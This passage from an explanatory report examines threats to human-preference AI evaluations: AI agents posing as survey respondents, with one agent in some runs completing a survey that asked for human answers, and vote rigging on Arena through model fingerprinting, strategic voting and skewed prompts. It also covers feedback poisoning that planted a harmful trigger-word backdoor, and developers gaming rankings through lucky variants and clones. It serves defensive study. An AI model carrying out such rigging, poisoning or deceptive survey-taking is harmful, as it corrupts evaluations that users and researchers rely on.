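| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help with written answers | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests for agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
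| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of automated software | 11–16% | 1% or less |

Mechanical Turk has the highest figure in every row. Because it has closed to new customers, this matters most for judgements evaluators have already collected. For the other platforms, the studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who get a chatbot's help, the group Xu and Malkin were trying to count. Prolific's 6% failure rate was also not significantly higher than the 2.4% among people tested in person.

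Gordon's team concluded that careless or dishonest people are a bigger problem than AI agents, and that the automated responses it detected looked more like those of older scripted bots. But Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined to collaborate, noting that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't test the tool. In Prolific's own trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but with so few people the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%.

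Agents can change a result even when they are a minority. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

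### What researchers have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about their own studies. Of these, 100 had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers, and 44 of those 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The problem directly affects the evaluation of AI, since 58 of the 100 had used crowds to evaluate model outputs.

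The 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers. A researcher who saw one AI-written answer counts the same as one who saw thousands. If each of the 100 researchers had read 100 answers and recognised every AI-written one, AI would need to have written only 0.6% of the answers for about 44 researchers to have seen at least one. If the researchers missed most AI-written answers, the true rate could be much higher. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report a case (60%), perhaps because they had read more answers.

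Their methods of detection were also uncertain. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion, the two most common clues. Yet Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower than other participants, taking a median of about ten minutes instead of six. The sample was also self-selected, as 401 people opened the survey and only 162 finished it. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to help fill it in.

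### How a good test can accuse mostly innocent people

Suppose an evaluator uses tests that catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Whether a flagged participant is probably an agent depends on how common agents are. With 1,000 participants:

| True share of agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are people |
|---|---|---|---|
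| 1% | 10 | 24 | 70% |
| 5% | 50 | 23 | 31% |
| 40% | 400 | 14 | 3% |

Removing everyone who fails an AI check is sensible on a platform with many AI agents, but on a panel with few, most of the people accused might be innocent, and they can lose their pay or their account. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers.

An evaluator who only wants to know how common agents are can correct for false alarms without deciding which participants are agents. If 6% of participants fail the tests, and all agents and 2.4% of people fail them, agents make up about 3.7% of the panel, since (6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 0.037. That estimate depends heavily on the 2.4%, which represents five of the 211 people tested. The 2.4% may also be too low, because the researchers chose their tests partly by how few of those same people failed them.

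A low overall flag rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human participants write their answers with a translation program and paste them in. If the tests flag 15 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, the overall rate is 2.4%. But removing everyone flagged would exclude 15% of the people who used a translation program and 1% of everyone else, which could change a ranking of how well models serve people who speak other languages.

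### What the defences cost

**Typing records** were the most effective single test that Zhang and colleagues tried. They flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the 211 people. Such records can reveal a lot about a person, including words they typed and then deleted, so WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises logging only patterns, such as typing versus pasting. The bigger limitation for evaluations of AI is that people vote by clicking, so someone who asks a chatbot on their phone which letter is better and then clicks on that letter leaves no typing to record.

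Knowing the tests in advance also helps an attacker. One expert who had seen all of the tests used by Zhang and colleagues built an agent that evaded the four it tried to beat. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it lost money, but agents are getting cheaper. Evaluators can respond by changing their tests regularly.

Asking participants not to use AI is easy and sometimes stops agents, though somebody determined to cheat can choose a model that will answer anyway. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to complete a version of their survey that asked for human answers. Claude's and Gemini's agents each refused in all 30 runs, while Perplexity's completed the survey in seven.

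**Identity checks** make it harder for an operator to run many accounts, because each one needs a new identity. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company checks identity documents to the standard banks use. But a check at sign-up doesn't show who completes a task six months later. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook.

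These checks exclude people without suitable documents and discourage people who have reason to stay anonymous. An undocumented immigrant is unlikely to upload a passport before testing how a chatbot answers questions about deportation. If no undocumented immigrants take part, the evaluator can't learn how well the chatbot serves them.

Supervised sessions, in person or by video, make it much harder to consult a chatbot secretly, so the votes are more trustworthy. But they are expensive, and participants need free time and either a way to travel or a private room with a camera. People may also write different prompts when a researcher is watching, which would make them less realistic.

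**Known panels**, whose members take part repeatedly, spread the cost of checking people over many studies and give the evaluator a history to compare new answers with. Westwood suggests recruiting people through their postal addresses, which makes it impractical to send an AI agent into a particular survey. Gordon and colleagues found that panels run directly by one company charged more but cost the least per good-quality response. However, long-serving panellists may become unusual judges. Arena's regular voters grew harsher over time, and someone who has compared hundreds of AI replies for money may no longer react to them as a new user would.

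## How easily can voters rig or flood the result?

Someone who lets a chatbot complete a survey usually wants the fee and doesn't care which answer wins. An attacker who wants a particular result does more damage per vote, because their votes all push the same way and don't cancel each other out. Attackers can also submit misleading prompts, comments or feedback.

### Why someone would rig a ranking

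A high rank can bring an AI developer customers, publicity and investment, as Fleisig and colleagues point out. People with no connection to a developer can profit too, because prediction markets take bets on Arena's ranking. The *TOPMODEL* contract on Kalshi, a betting exchange, pays $1 if a named model ranks first on Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on a set date. Polymarket, a rival exchange, takes bets on which company's model will rank first.

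Traders exchanged $36.3 million in Polymarket's "best AI model" market for December 2025 and $4.2 million in the one for October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025. The same contract can change hands many times, so an attacker could win much less than these totals suggest.

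A trader could still profit from rigging the votes. Suppose the trader holds contracts that will pay $10,000 if a certain model finishes first, and the model has a 20% chance of doing so. The contracts are worth about $2,000. If rigged votes raised the chance to 70%, the contracts would be worth about $7,000, so the trader could expect to profit if the rigging cost less than about $5,000.

Rigged votes only need to count until the exchange checks the ranking. Under Kalshi's terms, later corrections to the ranking don't change the payout, although the exchange can open a review before it settles. Castle, which sells bot detection, describes an example from music in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. In June 2026 a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi settled a market on that basis. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial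 streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has publicly shown that gamblers paid for the streams.

### Brigading and Sybil accounts

In brigading, a coordinated group enters an open vote or forum to push the result one way. When *Time* magazine held an online poll in 2009 on the world's most influential people, users of the message board 4chan put its founder, Christopher Poole, in first place. They also used programs that voted automatically to help arrange the top 21 names so that the first letters spelled a private joke.

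In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and advertised that it would learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts were users' own words, which Tay would repeat on request. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. It had tested Tay with a variety of people before the release, but people who agree to test a product rarely try to sabotage it.

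One person can also pose as many voters by running multiple accounts, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. John Douceur argued in a 2002 paper that a system can't reliably prevent them unless a trusted authority checks who people are.

An identity check makes it hard for one person to create fifty fake (Sybil) accounts, but it doesn't stop fifty real fans from following a link and voting for their favourite company. Fake votes are a routine problem on large websites. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that it was cancelling nearly two million a day.

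### Breaking the anonymity

An arena keeps its models anonymous, which gives it a protection that a magazine poll lacks. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues, including Arena's Angelopoulos and Chiang, tested how much protection this gives.

Voters can often identify a model by asking its name, but Arena's filter removes those votes. The researchers instead trained simple software on sample answers from 22 models. Each model tends to use distinctive wording, so with suitable prompts the software could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. A developer could recognise its own model even more easily, because it knows how it trained the model and can record the model's answers.

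The researchers then used Arena's past votes to simulate an attack. The attacker voted for the target model whenever the software detected it and abstained otherwise. An interaction is any battle the attacker started, whether or not they voted.

| Goal | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Move the second-placed model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Move the fifth-placed model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
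| Push the first-placed model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Move the last of 129 models up four places | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the attacker's effort goes into waiting for the target model to appear, because with 129 models and two places in each battle, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of battles. Low-ranked models are easier to move because they have fewer votes, so each extra vote has more effect.

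The vote counts probably understate how conspicuous the attack would be. They almost exactly match the number of battles in which the target would appear by chance, so they seem to leave out votes cast on false alarms. The simulation assumed a false-alarm rate of 5%, so over 45,000 interactions the attacker would vote in about 2,200 battles that didn't include the target, on top of the 700 or so that did.

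### Votes on other models' battles

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can influence a target model's ranking by voting on matchups between other models, because Arena's software estimates all the scores together.

Suppose model B is 3.5 points ahead of model A because B has won 5,050 of 10,000 battles against opponents exactly as strong as A. An attacker who wants to help A votes against B in 100 more battles. B has now won half its battles, 5,050 of 10,100, and has lost its lead, even though A took part in none of the 100 new battles. The attacker can also raise A's score by raising the scores of A's past opponents, because A's score depends on how strong they were.

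The paper's abstract reports that "hundreds" of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but its main test added 20,000 votes to about 1.7 million real ones. When the attacker voted in every battle, the target model rose about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in battles where it appeared. The target gained five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle.

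These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Min and colleagues' attacker votes in almost every battle, so one vote corresponds to roughly one of the other team's interactions. A few hundred votes would be a small fraction of the 45,000 interactions needed to take first place in the earlier simulation. But in several of Min and colleagues' tests, the target model started in 92nd place, and moving up from there is much easier than taking the lead.

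The main test also assumed that the attacker knew every model's identity. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. The target model rose by about five places when the attacker had the full voting history, and by about three when the attacker had only the published scores, which is closer to an outsider's position.

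### Strategic votes and skewed prompts

In November 2026 Fleisig and colleagues tested strategic voting on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 votes for each target model and measured how far it rose. A method that calculated the effect of every possible vote raised models by up to 20 places. A much faster rule of thumb raised them by up to 15, but it was better at getting models into the top five, succeeding with 15 models in separate trials, compared with eight for the slower method. Gaining two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

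Arena has this weakness because its scoring method resembles the Borda count. Under the Borda count, supporters of one candidate can help it by ranking its strongest rival below candidates they like less. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that voters do this in Kiribati, which uses the method for some elections. Nauru uses a variant that gives much more weight to voters' first choices, and the tactic seems far less effective there.

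The researchers also tested strategic prompting, an attack that uses only honest votes. The attacker picks a kind of prompt that suits the target model, then votes for whichever answer is better. Suppose a model wins 48% of its battles in English but 65% in Hungarian. If Hungarian makes up 1% of the prompts and English the rest, the model wins 48.2% overall. If a campaign raises the Hungarian share to 10%, the model wins 49.7% and gains about 11 rating points, enough to climb three or four places near the top of the ranking.

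In the simulations, skewed prompts raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such prompts could change a model's rank. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th, and prompts in Scots moved another from 46th to 32nd.

The gains for rare languages are probably too high. Fleisig and colleagues simulated new battles by copying old ones, and they included any language with at least 20 battles. Twenty battles between pairs of models can include at most 40 of the 55 models, so a model's best language could easily be one in which it was lucky once or twice. Copying those results thousands of times makes that luck look like skill. However, the researchers also found gains of up to 14 places when they divided prompts by broad features instead, such as whether a prompt involved mathematics or creativity, and luck in tiny samples is less likely to explain those gains.

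A skewed set of prompts is also hard to condemn, because ordinary users can produce one too. If a thousand Hungarians discovered the site and asked about their homework, they would change the ranking in the same way as a campaign, and the site would have good reason to welcome them. A campaign's effects can also last after it ends. If researchers later reuse the prompts to test new models, those tests will favour models like the one the attacker was promoting.

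### Would this work on the live site?

All three teams worked with old data, and none tried to change the real ranking. For their main results, Fleisig and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can tell which models are answering. In a separate test of this assumption, their methods identified publicly downloadable models with more than 80% precision, but identified models available only through a company's service about 40–50% of the time.

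The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. Arena's text ranking has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as the dataset, so a gain that took 2,000 rigged votes in the simulation might take 100,000 there. Arena's code and search rankings are closer in size to the dataset.

Honest votes dilute an attack only slowly. In Min and colleagues' tests, adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the target model's gain by only about one place in the ranking. Since May 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning some single-model chats into battles between two random models and counting the results.

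A model's score is easier to rig when that model has few votes, even if the ranking as a whole has many. Suppose a new model has just reached the minimum of 1,000 votes and has won half of its battles against average opponents. Fifty rigged wins would raise its win rate to 52.4% and its score by about 17 points. The same fifty wins would add less than half a point to the score of a model with 50,000 votes.

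### What each defence stops and costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues describe the cost of an attack with a simple formula:

$$\text{cost} = (\text{accounts} \times \text{price of each}) + (\text{interactions} \times \text{price of each}) + \text{cost of recognising the models}$$

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per interaction, so nearly all the expense is in recognising the models, which the researchers estimated would cost $440. Arena already had some defences at the time, and most of those described below work by raising what an attacker must spend on either accounts or interactions.

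| Defence | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Creating many accounts | Real people acting together | Less privacy |
| CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) | Cheap automated voting | Paid solving services and capable AI agents | Extra effort, especially for people with disabilities |
| Rate limits | Many votes from one account | Votes spread over many accounts | Keen voters have to stop |
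| Anomaly detection | Voting very differently from everyone else | Attackers who mostly vote like ordinary users | People with unusual tastes may lose their votes |
| Equal weighting of prompt groups | Flooding the site with one kind of prompt | Rigged votes in small groups | Common requests count for less |

**Login requirements and rate limits** work best together. An attacker who needs 45,000 interactions in a month needs 30 accounts if each can start 50 battles a day, and 300 if the limit is five. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, for example the median number of prompts per user, but that would stop half of honest users from sending as many prompts as they do now. It would also fit poorly with Arena's invitation to submit as many prompts and votes as people like.

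Requiring users to log in can also change what the site measures. The researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. For example, someone might not ask about a rash or a debt if the site has their email address.

CAPTCHAs add a cost to each action, because attackers can pay services to solve them. In January 2025, Arena was already using Cloudflare's bot protection and was adding Google's reCAPTCHA. Neither is likely to stop a capable AI agent on its own, since both missed most of the agents in the survey tests by Rilla and colleagues.

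A site could also ignore or discount repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would add $2.20 to the attacker's cost for each interaction, because the attacker would have to train new recognition software for every prompt. Moving from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. That estimate may be too high, since Min and colleagues' software still worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training.

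Anomaly detection compares each person's votes with the usual pattern. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flagged anyone whose votes would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include the model they were targeting, but it missed those who voted for the higher-ranked model in these battles.

The same threshold would flag about 10,000 of a million honest voters. In September 2025 Arena introduced a filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes, so it may be better at catching careless voters than clever attackers.

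The researchers considered publishing a slightly false ranking to catch attackers who copy the public one. Anyone whose votes followed its errors would be exposed. Larger errors would catch more attackers but also mislead everyone else more, and when neighbouring models are only about three points apart, even small errors would change their order.

Leaderboard operators can also look for suspicious votes instead of suspicious people. Researchers found that deleting two votes could change the top-ranked model, and according to the news site The Decoder, they recommended screening ratings for outliers. Min and colleagues tried a strict version, which discards a vote for the weaker model when the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning. The model they were trying to promote still gained more than six places.

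The filter also discards honest votes. If a model really wins 75% of its battles against a weaker rival, the filter deletes the 25% it lost, so the model appears never to lose to that rival. A milder version might examine upsets only when they come from the same accounts, but that would again require identifying voters.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting how many battles a user can view without voting, because an attacker who votes only when a particular model appears skips nearly all of them. But most ordinary conversations on Arena also end without a vote, so a strict limit would restrict many honest users.

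**Equal weighting** is a defence against skewed prompts. The site groups prompts by language or subject, calculates a result for each group, and gives every group the same influence on the final score. A flood of Hungarian prompts then changes only the Hungarian result. But if English has 50,000 battles and Scots has 50, each Scots vote counts a thousand times as much as an English one, so a few rigged Scots votes could do more damage than before. The site could instead weight languages by their share of AI users, as in post-stratification, and merge the smallest groups. It would still have to choose the groups in advance, and an attacker could look for a kind of prompt that the groups don't separate.

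None of these defences would stop someone rich enough to hire many real people to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept this and aim only to make an attack expensive. A cost of $10,000 is enough to deter a trader who hopes to gain $5,000, but it might not deter a company that expects a top ranking to bring in millions.

### Has anyone rigged Arena's votes?

In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking through hostile votes. There seems to be no public record of a later attack, and Arena's changelog for late April to late October 2026 lists none.

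This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker who mostly votes like other people leaves little trace, and outsiders can't search the full voting record. Arena also has a commercial reason not to publicise an attack. On the other hand, the attack is harder in practice than in the simulations, and developers can influence their ranking legitimately, such as by training models to write in the style voters like.

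The timing of votes may also help reveal rigging, which is most profitable just before betting markets settle. A burst of votes for one model from new accounts in the last days of the month would be worth investigating, although new models and news coverage also bring bursts of honest votes.

### Troll comments and poisoned feedback

Open consultations can attract fake participants on a much larger scale. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and one 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million against it.

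A consultation about AI could face the same problem if anyone can join. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited the participants for their exercise, which made it hard for outsiders to flood, but they still had to remove nonsense from the proposals. That takes judgement, because an offensive proposal may be a joke or somebody's sincere opinion.

Bridging rules, which require support from groups that usually disagree, make it harder for a coordinated group to push a proposal through but easier to block one. Suppose two opinion groups have 660 and 340 members, and 90% of each supports a rule. Multiplying the two groups' support gives a bridging score of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is above the cut-off of about 0.72 in Anthropic's exercise. Then 100 hostile accounts join and reject the rule, but vote like the smaller group on other questions so that they are counted as part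 of it. Support in that group falls to 306 out of 440, or about 70%, and the score falls to 0.63, so the rule fails. In a simple majority vote, support would have fallen only from 90% to 82%, and the rule would have passed.

Hostile feedback can do more lasting damage if a developer trains a model on it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, and Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models. Hostile feedback could therefore affect people who never visited the site where it was given.

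In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr corrupted some of the human comparisons used to train a chatbot, so that they favored harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to distort the predictions of the reward model, the part of the training system that predicts which answers people prefer. It took about 5% to make the finished chatbot reliably give harmful answers when the word appeared.

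An attacker would find it very hard to supply 5% of all the feedback on a popular product, but might not need that much to achieve a narrow aim. Suppose only 200 people a month rate a chatbot's answers about a small company. Another 20 accounts run by a competitor could supply about 9% of the feedback on that subject while remaining a negligible share of the total. In experiments published in 2025, Almog Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user could plant false information in a model by rating its answers, if the developer then trained on those ratings.

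Developers can limit manipulation by checking feedback before they use it and by capping how much any one person contributes. In 2022 researchers at Meta compared ways of training chatbots on conversations that included trolls, and found that judging each person by their behaviour over many conversations worked better than judging each message separately. This method needs a history of behaviour, which a new Sybil account doesn't have. A developer could ignore new accounts until they have a history, but would then learn nothing from honest newcomers, who may notice problems that regular users have stopped seeing.

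## How can AI developers tilt a public ranking?

AI developers decide which models to enter in a ranking, how many versions to test and which one to release. Each of these choices can raise a score even if every vote is honest. Most of these methods are within the rules, and a developer may benefit from some of them without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Choosing the luckiest variant

In private testing, a developer enters unreleased models on an arena under anonymous labels, and only the developer sees the results. Shortly before a launch, a developer often has several variants of its new model, each trained slightly differently. It can test them all and release the one with the highest score.

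Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Each one's measured score is its true strength plus a random error, because different voters judge each variant on different prompts. The typical size of that error is called the standard error. A single variant has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors above its true strength, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will. The developer will choose the variant with the highest score, which on average is 1.54 standard errors too high.

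With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points on Arena's scale. The table shows the average boost from luck when all the variants are equally good:

| Variants tested | Boost in standard errors | Points with 1,000 votes each | Points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
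| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Near the top of the ranking, a 17-point boost raises a model five or six places. The boost disappears if the site discards the private votes and starts again after the release. If the site keeps them, the boost shrinks as new votes come in, and adding 2,000 votes to the original 1,000 would cut it from 17 points to about six.

Variants usually differ a little in strength, so private testing also finds real improvements. If the true strengths of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer after 1,000 votes each will appear about 35 points stronger than the average variant. About 27 of those points are real and eight are luck. New votes remove only the luck, so a developer that tests ten variants still has an advantage over one that has to choose without arena votes.

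Even those 27 points measure only how much Arena's voters like the chosen variant.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million battles and 243 models, and argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discusses this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations but disputed many of the findings.

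| Charge | LMArena's reply | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers could privately test many variants | The policy was public and open to everyone | Whether all developers knew |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The figure comes from an arbitrary simulation, and the real boost is about 11 | How much real variants differ |
| Identical copies got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlapped | Very little, since both statements are true |
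| Open models get a small share of the data | Their share is 40.9% | Mainly which models count as open |
| Large developers' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to please users | Whether that is fair |
| The site retired models without saying so | It will mark retired models clearly | Little |
| Training on arena data gives gains of up to 112% | The test used an AI judge instead of voters | How much a model would gain on Arena itself |

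**Private testing.** Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for questions about images. Google had ten variants on the main site, and academic labs had none.

LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised that a future version would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version was unclear. It cited the nine unreleased models it had tested for Cohere since January 2025 as evidence of equal treatment. This is weak evidence because at least four of them were part of the researchers' investigation, and Cohere had never tested privately on the site before.

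The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much testing several variants raises a score. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena was right that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table of lucky scores. Near the top of the ranking, 11 points amounts to three or four places, though LMArena called such boosts minimal.

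The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. With so few votes, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap therefore doesn't measure the models' quality, as LMArena pointed out, but it shows that a developer could gain several places by publishing only the luckier result. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is less likely to be pure chance.

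**Access to votes and prompts.** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the smaller developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. They put the share at 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 models they classed as fully open-source. LMArena objected to the 8.9% figure, but the two categories together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%.

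Developers that run their own models can record every prompt the site sends them. More model variants bring more prompts, and Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. These recorded prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To test how useful such data could be, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with a Llama model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

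| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% gain is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena was right that it doesn't show how far the model would climb in a ranking based on human votes. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but the correlation might not hold for a model trained on arena data. They interpreted the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to the arena without improving more generally. That interpretation is slightly too strong, because a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests.

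**Retired models.** By the researchers' count, the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a score based on an older mix of prompts, and its old battles still affect its opponents' scores.

### What happened with Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, it advertised an arena score of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick. Meta said in a note with one of the charts that it had optimised this version for conversation. The version of Maverick that people could download was a different one.

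Within days, the arena's operators said on X that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read its answers, many of which were long, chatty and full of emojis. When the operators added the downloadable version to the ranking, it came in around 32nd.

If 27 equally good variants each received 1,000 votes, the top scorer would gain only about 22 points by luck, which can't explain a fall of 30 places. The score was misleading because people took it for the score of a model they could use. More votes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because voters really did prefer the experimental version.

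Meta denied training Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had not led that team.

### Arena's rules since then

Arena last updated its policy on 30 April 2026. It answers some of these complaints much better than others.

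| Rule | Complaint it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer may test several unreleased variants, if the system has room | Unequal access to private tests | There is no fixed limit, and only the developer sees the results |
| A score based on private votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive | Lucky scores | Developers can still choose the variant that voters like best |
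| A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't | Llama 4 | A developer can still train the public version to win votes |
| Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it starts, and Arena publishes the score | Hiding bad results | Developers can still withdraw unreleased models |
| Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more | Unequal exposure | The rule sets no upper limit |
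| Arena publishes a list of retired models | Unannounced removals | Retired models still get no votes on newer prompts |

The rule about identical models is the clearest improvement because it would have applied to Llama 4. If a model breaks the rule, Arena can remove it until Arena has tested the public version.

The rule on preliminary scores is also useful, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. In 2025 LMArena planned to require 2,000, and only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The newer rule covers any model tested anonymously before its release. It doesn't specify whether the private votes still count after that. If they do, some of the boost from luck will remain.

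Arena hasn't adopted the two changes to private testing that Singh and colleagues considered most important: publishing every result and limiting each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Publishing every result would let readers see how many attempts a developer had made. But it might discourage developers from testing experimental models, and LMArena says this testing benefits the public as well as the developer. Publishing only the number of variants would be a compromise, since readers could estimate the effect of luck without seeing the failed attempts.

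Arena still gives developers the conversations from their private tests, so the complaint about data remains largely unanswered. Its policy reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Even if reweighting keeps the scores unbiased, as Arena says, a model that appears less often has a wider confidence interval, and its developer learns less from the site.

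### Why an extra copy is an extra chance

A developer can also benefit from luck without private tests, by publicly entering several copies of the same model. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy receives different votes, so its score has a different random error, and the developer can advertise whichever copy ranks highest.

Suppose ten developers each enter one model, and all ten models are equally good. Each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, it owns five of the 14 models in the ranking, so its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. With *n* developers, one of which enters *k* copies, that developer's chance is k/(k + n − 1), which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

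Clones also give every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the developer that entered them. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The extra chance of winning that clones provide then outweighs this effect, provided the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about. The proof assumes that all voters share one scale, so cloning works even when the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters perfectly.

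The researchers estimated the gains by simulating new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. A single clone moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were largest in smaller rankings, such as those for coding and expert prompts, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller in the main text ranking, and the top models gained almost nothing because they had little room to rise.

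A ban on clones would be hard to enforce. Arena often can't inspect the inner workings of a proprietary model, and a developer could change a copy slightly so that it no longer looked identical.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require the site to detect clones. Each developer must rank its own models from best to worst. The site calculates scores from the votes as usual, then gives each model the lowest score among its own and those of all the models its developer ranked above it.

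Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true strength is 1500, and has to name one as its first choice. One copy happens to score 1510 and the other 1490, and either could be the lucky one:

| Scores from the votes | Developer's best score today | Scores after the correction | Developer's best score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice 1510, second choice 1490 | 1510 | 1510 and 1490 | 1510 |
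| First choice 1490, second choice 1510 | 1510 | 1490 and 1490 | 1490 |
| Average | 1510 | | 1500 |

Under the present method, the developer gets a score of 1510 whichever copy is lucky. After the correction, it averages 1500, the same as it would expect from a single copy, because the copies are identical and the developer can't know in advance which one to put first.

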